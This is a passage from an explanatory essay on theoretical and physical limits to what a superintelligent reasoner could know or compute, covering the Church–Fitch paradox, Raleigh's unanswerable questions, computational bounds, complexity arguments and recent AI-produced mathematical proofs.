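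The theorem guarantees only that the device fails to infer one yes-or-no fact. Another device could report that fact, and the first could look it up a moment later. Wolpert concedes that such limits are often irrelevant, because we usually want a device to infer particular facts, not every possible one. His theorem allows for a reasoner that could predict every earthquake and cure every disease.

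The limit matters more when other people hear the answers. Suppose the reasoner has to tell Ann whether she will leave by the left-hand door, and Ann is determined to prove it wrong. She will do the opposite of whatever it tells her, so it can't tell her a correct prediction, although it could write one down and hide it from her. People would often react to forecasts that the reasoner gave governments or investors, but most would not try to do the exact opposite, so it could usually allow for their reactions, as the navigation app does.

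### The Church–Fitch theorem

Another limit follows from the existence of unknown truths and does not depend on prediction or machines. The number of raindrops that fell on Lisbon in 1800, for example, was either even or odd, and probably nobody will ever know which. The American logician Frederic Fitch used one unknown truth like this to derive a truth that nobody *could* know. He published the proof in 1963 but had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

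Let K*p* mean that somebody, at some time, knows *p*. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. In symbols, *p* and not-K*p*.
2. Suppose somebody knew this whole fact: K(*p* and not-K*p*).
3. Anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and also knows B. So K*p*, and K(not-K*p*).
4. People can know only what is true. So K(not-K*p*) implies not-K*p*.
5. K*p* and not-K*p* contradict each other, so line 2 is false.
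6. Lines 2 to 5 relied only on logic and the meaning of "know", so line 2 could not have been true in any circumstances.
7. Therefore "*p* and not-K*p*" is true, but nobody could know it.

So if every truth is knowable, then every truth *is* known by somebody at some time. Otherwise there would be a truth *p* that nobody ever knows, and by line 7, there would be a truth that nobody could know.

Suppose the number of raindrops was even. Somebody with enough patience and equipment might have counted them and found this out. But nobody could know that the number was even *and that nobody ever knows it*, because learning the first part would make the second part false. Truths that nobody knows *yet* don't raise this problem. Tomorrow, somebody could learn that it rained today and that nobody knew it at the time.

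The theorem allows for omniscience, because its proof starts from an unknown truth, and there would be none if somebody knew every truth. But it rules out a more modest claim, that a reasoner could know any truth it chose to investigate even though it will never investigate most of them. Suppose *p* is a truth that this reasoner never learns. By the same proof, it could not know both that *p* is true and that it never learns *p*. Somebody else could know this. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (2023) points out that a truth can be unknowable for one agent and not for another.

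Dividing the work between several reasoners doesn't help much. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan, 2026) discusses a related result by the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone, which shows that if every truth is known to at least one of two reasoners, then one of them knows every truth. Otherwise the first would not know some truth *p* and the second would not know some truth *q*, so neither would know "*p* and *q*", which is also a truth. The same reasoning works for any finite number of reasoners.

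### Ways to resist the theorem

Philosophers who think truth depends on what people can find out have tried hard to avoid the Church–Fitch conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

Robert Nozick questioned line 3, since his theory of knowledge allows someone to know "A and B" without knowing both parts. But Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago found versions of the proof that don't need this step.

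Other critics change the logic. In intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, showing that a statement can't be false isn't enough to show that it is true. If every truth is knowable, the argument then shows that no truth is forever unknown, but not that somebody knows each truth. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) therefore calls the paradox a "pseudo-problem" that arises only from a classical point of view. This is reasonable for mathematics, but the raindrops are a harder case. Even in intuitionistic logic, if every truth is knowable and nobody ever knows that the number was even, then it wasn't even. Likewise, if nobody ever knows that it was odd, it wasn't odd. So we could not consistently say that nobody will ever know which it was.

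Dorothy Edgington kept ordinary logic but changed what has to be knowable. On her view, if *p* is true in our actual situation, somebody in some possible situation could know that it is true *in ours*. Someone in a possible world where people counted the raindrops might know that in our world the number was even and nobody ever knew it. Williamson objected that this person has no contact with our world, and so no clear way to single it out in thought. Edgington later replied that the two worlds might share enough history to make this possible.

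One can also make exceptions to the principle that every truth is knowable. Neil Tennant claims only that a truth is knowable if supposing that somebody knows it doesn't lead to a contradiction. This avoids the theorem, but critics complain that this is the only reason for the exception. Fan instead suggests that two propositions a person can grasp may combine into one that nobody can grasp, so the principle need not cover "*p* and not-K*p*". This could be right for some enormously complicated combinations. But "the number was even, and nobody will ever know it" is easy to grasp, so it is a poor candidate for an exception.

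Williamson thinks there is no paradox to solve. He calls the result "an affront" to certain philosophical theories but not to common sense, and says that overlooking such a simple counterexample was an embarrassment for those theories. Other philosophers find it strange that a few lines of logic can show that if every truth could be known, every truth is known. The proof looks sound, though, and people had little reason to expect every truth to be knowable.

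### Questions that nobody will ever answer

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we can never identify a specific scientific question that science will never answer, because future science will use concepts we can't yet imagine. In the nineteenth century, for example, Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but within a few decades scientists were finding out by analysing starlight. Rescher then concluded that science could never settle whether unanswerable scientific questions exist, and he gave this question as an example of one. Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* points out that this contradicts Rescher's own argument, because he has identified a specific question that science will never answer.

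Raleigh turns this mistake into a proof. Let Q be the question "Is there a specific yes-or-no question about the world that nobody will ever answer?" "Nobody" covers every physical being that ever exists, including aliens. We can answer "yes" to Q only by identifying such a question.

1. Suppose we knew that nobody will ever answer Q.
2. Q is itself a question about the world, since it depends on what people and other beings eventually find out.
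3. So we would know of a specific question, namely Q, that nobody will ever answer it.
4. We would therefore know that the answer to Q is "yes", and so we would have answered it.
5. But if we knew that nobody will ever answer Q, this would be true. That is a contradiction.

So nobody will ever know that Q will go unanswered, even if it does. Raleigh's second result is about the opposite possibility. Suppose we knew that nobody will ever know that Q *will* receive an answer. Given the first result, nobody would ever know the answer to "Will anyone answer Q?" We would then have found a specific unanswerable question, which would answer Q. We would also know that we had answered it, which contradicts the supposition.

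Raleigh admits that both proofs assume Q is a genuine question. The question "How fast does the Earth move through the ether?" also seemed genuine until physicists abandoned the idea of an ether.

Rescher's original claim is open to doubt. New concepts might help with questions that need a better theory, but the number of raindrops in 1800 is unknown because nobody recorded it. If we can know that nobody will ever recover that number, we have an example of a question we know will never be answered, and the answer to Q is "yes". Raleigh's first result would still hold, but only because the statement that Q will go unanswered would be false, and nobody can know a false statement.

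### What self-reference does in each result

These results resemble Gödel's first theorem, but they depend on self-reference in different ways:

| Result | Central sentence or question | How it comes to be about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first theorem | "F does not prove G", where G is this sentence | Code numbers let statements about numbers describe proofs |
| Self-prediction | "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" | The answer is an event in the world that the question is about |
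| Church–Fitch theorem | "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" | It doesn't |
| Raleigh's first result | "Is there a question that nobody will ever answer?" | It is one of the questions it covers |

A physical predictor's answers are already among the events it might have to predict, so it doesn't need Gödel's code numbers. Wolpert stresses that his devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves. The question about the midnight states in H, for example, doesn't mention the device, but the correct answer is always the opposite of the one the device gives.

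The Church–Fitch theorem doesn't need arithmetic because its language already has a symbol, K, that applies directly to any statement. Its central sentence is about *p* and doesn't refer to itself, unlike "Nobody knows this sentence", which leads to a paradox much like the liar.

But the Church–Fitch proof has to start with an unknown truth, whereas Gödel's proof constructs an unprovable one. Anyone who knows that F is consistent can add the missing truth to F as an axiom, but we can't add the missing truth about the raindrops to what we know in the same way. We can write down "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" and "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows it". If nobody ever finds out which it was, one of these sentences is true, but nobody could know which.

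## How far real machines are from these limits

The theorems of Turing, Gödel and Wolpert apply even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Any superintelligence that people could build would have limited computing power, and it might run out of time or energy on an answerable question long before it met one that its axioms leave open.

### How much matter can compute

A computer changes physically at every step, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to reach a clearly distinct state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that used its entire mass as energy.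 By *E* = *mc*², that is about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

Lloyd doesn't predict that engineers will get anywhere near these limits. An ordinary laptop uses billions of electrons to store one bit, and almost all of its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) derives tighter limits, about a thousand times lower for a computer that works in parallel and a billion times lower for one that takes its steps one at a time.

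Heat is a more immediate problem. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. A data centre that used a gigawatt for a year could erase at most about 10^37 bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid releasing this heat by never erasing anything, but nobody has built a powerful computer that works this way.

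In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to all the matter in the observable universe. Since the Big Bang, that matter can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. A deliberately high estimate for all the computers built by 2001 is about 10^31 operations.

Suppose a door opens for only one setting of 400 on–off switches, and the only way to test a setting is to try it. There are 2^400 settings, or about 2.6 × 10^120. If all the matter in the observable universe had been trying them since the Big Bang, one per operation, it would at best be finishing about now. The problem is decidable, because an unlimited reasoner could try every setting, but it is infeasible for a real machine. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try every setting of 168 switches in a second, but only 193 switches in a year, because each extra switch doubles the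 number of settings.

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way for quantum computers to search in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. For 400 switches this is about 2^200 steps, which Lloyd's computer could perform in about a century. With 800 switches, the problem would be out of reach again.

### Finding short proofs

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call it inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. Aaronson admits that this distinction is rough, since a method that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes *n*^10,000. But efficient methods have usually turned out to be practical, and exponential ones impractical.

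P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. A large Sudoku-style puzzle is in NP because a completed grid is quick to check, however hard it was to complete. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine could find a proof of at most *n* symbols, if there is one, in about *K* × *n* or *K* × *n*² steps, where *K* is a fixed number. For *n* = 1,000 and *K* = 1,000, the second formula gives a billion steps, compared with 2^1000 for trying every string. If we allow any fixed power of *n* instead of the square, Gödel's question becomes the problem later named P versus NP. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it.

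If P and NP were the same, and the efficient method for solving NP problems were also fast in practice, a machine could find a proof of any theorem with a proof short enough for a person to read. It would still find no proof of a statement that its axioms leave open. If P and NP are different, a reasoner could fail to find an existing proof short enough to fit in a book.

Some theorems have no short proof. No program can calculate, for every statement, a length within which its proof must appear if it has one. So whatever computable limit we set on proof length based on a statement's length, some theorems need far longer proofs. For example, for some number *n*, Peano arithmetic can prove a certain statement of *n* symbols only with a proof of more than 2^(2^*n*) symbols. A real reasoner might need a new axiom to reach such a theorem, even though it follows from the old ones, because stronger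 axioms can make proofs much shorter.

In October 2026 an AI system overturned the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about hard problems that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of the switch problem in which each clue allows three possibilities, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on", and the task is to find a setting that satisfies every clue. Computer scientists can efficiently translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, including Gödel's search for short proofs. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

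*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. The blogger had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, since OpenAI had a version checked in Lean and other researchers had already posted simpler proofs. The new method takes about 2^(*Cn* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, where *C* is a constant. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. With *C* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is still half of *n* when *n* is 2^256, or about 10^77.

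This result doesn't make the hard cases easy. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would "require significant further research", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the result leaves P versus NP open. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof but said that their participation did not certify it.

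Another AI result suggests that some problems really are hard. The permanent of a square table of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 13 × 13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have efficient methods for calculating the determinant but have found none for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a proof by Claude that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent. This would settle an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The proof passed Lean's checks, but Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked it.

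### Whether complexity keeps AI weak

Some critics of AI forecasts argue that complexity would leave even a very intelligent machine only slightly ahead of people. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except in small cases.
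3. The best reasoner can therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Handling slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern mainly argues against the writer Ramez Naam, who imagined that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI, so the improvement would peter out.

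Gwern rejects premise 1 because these classifications concern the worst case and usually apply to exact answers. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet programmers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. People can often solve the cases that arise in practice by using their special features, or they can change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

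Premise 3 is true of the door with 400 switches, where a million times more computing power allows only 20 more switches. But if the number of steps grows as *n*², the same increase allows a problem a thousand times larger. Theorists also leave out constant factors, so one reasoner can run its programs thousands of times faster than another that faces the same growth in difficulty. Gwern adds that Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable AI could acquire more.

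Against premises 4 and 5, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects and compound. For example, if two companies start with equal output and one grows by 1 per cent a week relative to the other, its output will be 1.7 times as large after a year and about 177 times after ten. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even bet has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets.

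These replies are convincing against the claim that complexity imposes a low ceiling, but they don't show how large AI's advantage will be, which depends on the tasks. Some problems may have no useful approximation or special feature to exploit, and those would be hard for a superintelligence too.

### What AI systems have proved

In October 2025 OpenAI researchers wrongly announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found solutions already in print. A year later the claims were much larger, and computers could check much of the evidence.

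On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counts 722, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

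The checking is far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had come out without full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

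Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Australian Computer Society, 2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A proof that nobody understands may establish a truth, but it gives mathematicians few ideas to use elsewhere.

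Lean doesn't remove the need for people either, because someone has to check that the statement it verifies is the intended one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thought the Lean version was probably a real solution. The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is about the statement itself. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved.

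Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed stricter tests. For a day after its release in November 2026, volunteers looked for faults in it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the version of the hypothesis that experts had already written and vetted. Checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

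The proof would be too long for anyone to check by hand if printed out, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alpöge said he had published it before mastering all the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

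Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Gödel's second theorem makes this slightly less reassuring, because it applies to Lean's axioms as well as ZFC's.

Few people expected the result so soon. According to the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a forecasting site had still predicted it for 2035 a week earlier, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Afterwards, the probability on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Zvi thinks this was an overreaction, but that the old figure was too low.

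This record shows that AI systems are improving quickly at finding proofs. It neither confirms nor refutes a limit on what is provable, because every problem they solved had a proof to find. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which would show how often it succeeds. But that list wouldn't show whether an unsolved problem had no proof in the usual axioms or had one that the model missed.

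### Whether famous problems might be unprovable

Before November 2026, one could reasonably wonder whether the Riemann hypothesis had stayed open for 167 years because ZFC could not settle it. A *proof* that ZFC couldn't settle it would have shown it was true. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a simple form of the hypothesis. For a whole number *n*, let *H* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*^*H* ln *H*. For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, just under the limit of about 28.3.

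If a particular *n* breaks this rule, a calculation can show it, so the hypothesis is a Π₁ sentence, like Goldbach's conjecture. A proof that it is independent of ZFC would therefore also show that it is true.

The Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a proof exists in ZFC, because Lean's system is stronger than ZFC. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that it is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. It would be very surprising, though, if a theorem about primes needed such enormous sets.

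For some other conjectures, a proof that ZFC could not settle them would not immediately show whether they were true. The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has no single counterexample that a program could check, because refuting it would require showing that no more pairs exist beyond some point. The claim that P and NP are different has a similar form: for every program and every efficient time limit, there is an input on which the program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time.

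ZFC does leave open some questions that mathematicians asked for their own sake. Besides the continuum hypothesis, the best-known example is probably Whitehead's problem in algebra, which Saharon Shelah proved independent in 1974. But both concern uncountable sets, which are larger than the set of natural numbers. Nobody has shown that any of the famous open problems about whole numbers is independent of ZFC. Their age is poor evidence that they are, since Fermat's Last Theorem was open for longer than most of them have been and was eventually proved.

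### Limits that everyone shares

Writers often use a limit on computers to draw conclusions about how computers compare with people. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, and concluded that people who work on hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". But as Gwern points out, chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of superhuman AI, are computationally hard in just the way he describes. The Indian Express editorial that cited Gödel against superintelligence similarly doesn't show that a limit on computers gives people an advantage over them.

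A limit that applies to every reasoner doesn't show how far one reasoner can surpass another. Neither a cyclist nor the Parker Solar Probe can travel faster than light, but the probe passed the Sun at about 690,000 kilometres per hour, more than 20,000 times faster than a cyclist. Aaronson makes the same point about complexity in a passage that Gwern quotes. If P and NP are different, that probably limits human brains as well as computers, and to outdo us a machine would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours.

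A limit shared by humans and machines would leave machines little room to surpass humans only if humans were already close to it. Progress on the Busy Beaver numbers suggests that they are not. People have proved only the first five values, far short of the 215 states at which ZFC, if consistent, is known to be unable to determine the value. ZFC may fail much earlier, perhaps even at six states, but every month people still settle whether more six-state machines halt. A computer that settled every six-state case that ZFC can settle would be far ahead of every human mathematician so far, without proving anything that Gödel's theorem rules out.

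If human beings have an insight that no program can match, as Lucas and Penrose believed, the limit would apply to machines and not to people. Even then, Gödel's theorems would guarantee only that people could know some truths that a given machine could not. The machine could still be much better at designing drugs, writing software or proving most theorems.

An actual superintelligence would therefore probably run into other obstacles before incompleteness. It could not finish a search that takes 2^400 steps, even if the answer follows from axioms it already has, and its forecasts could fail because it lacks measurements, however much computing power it has.
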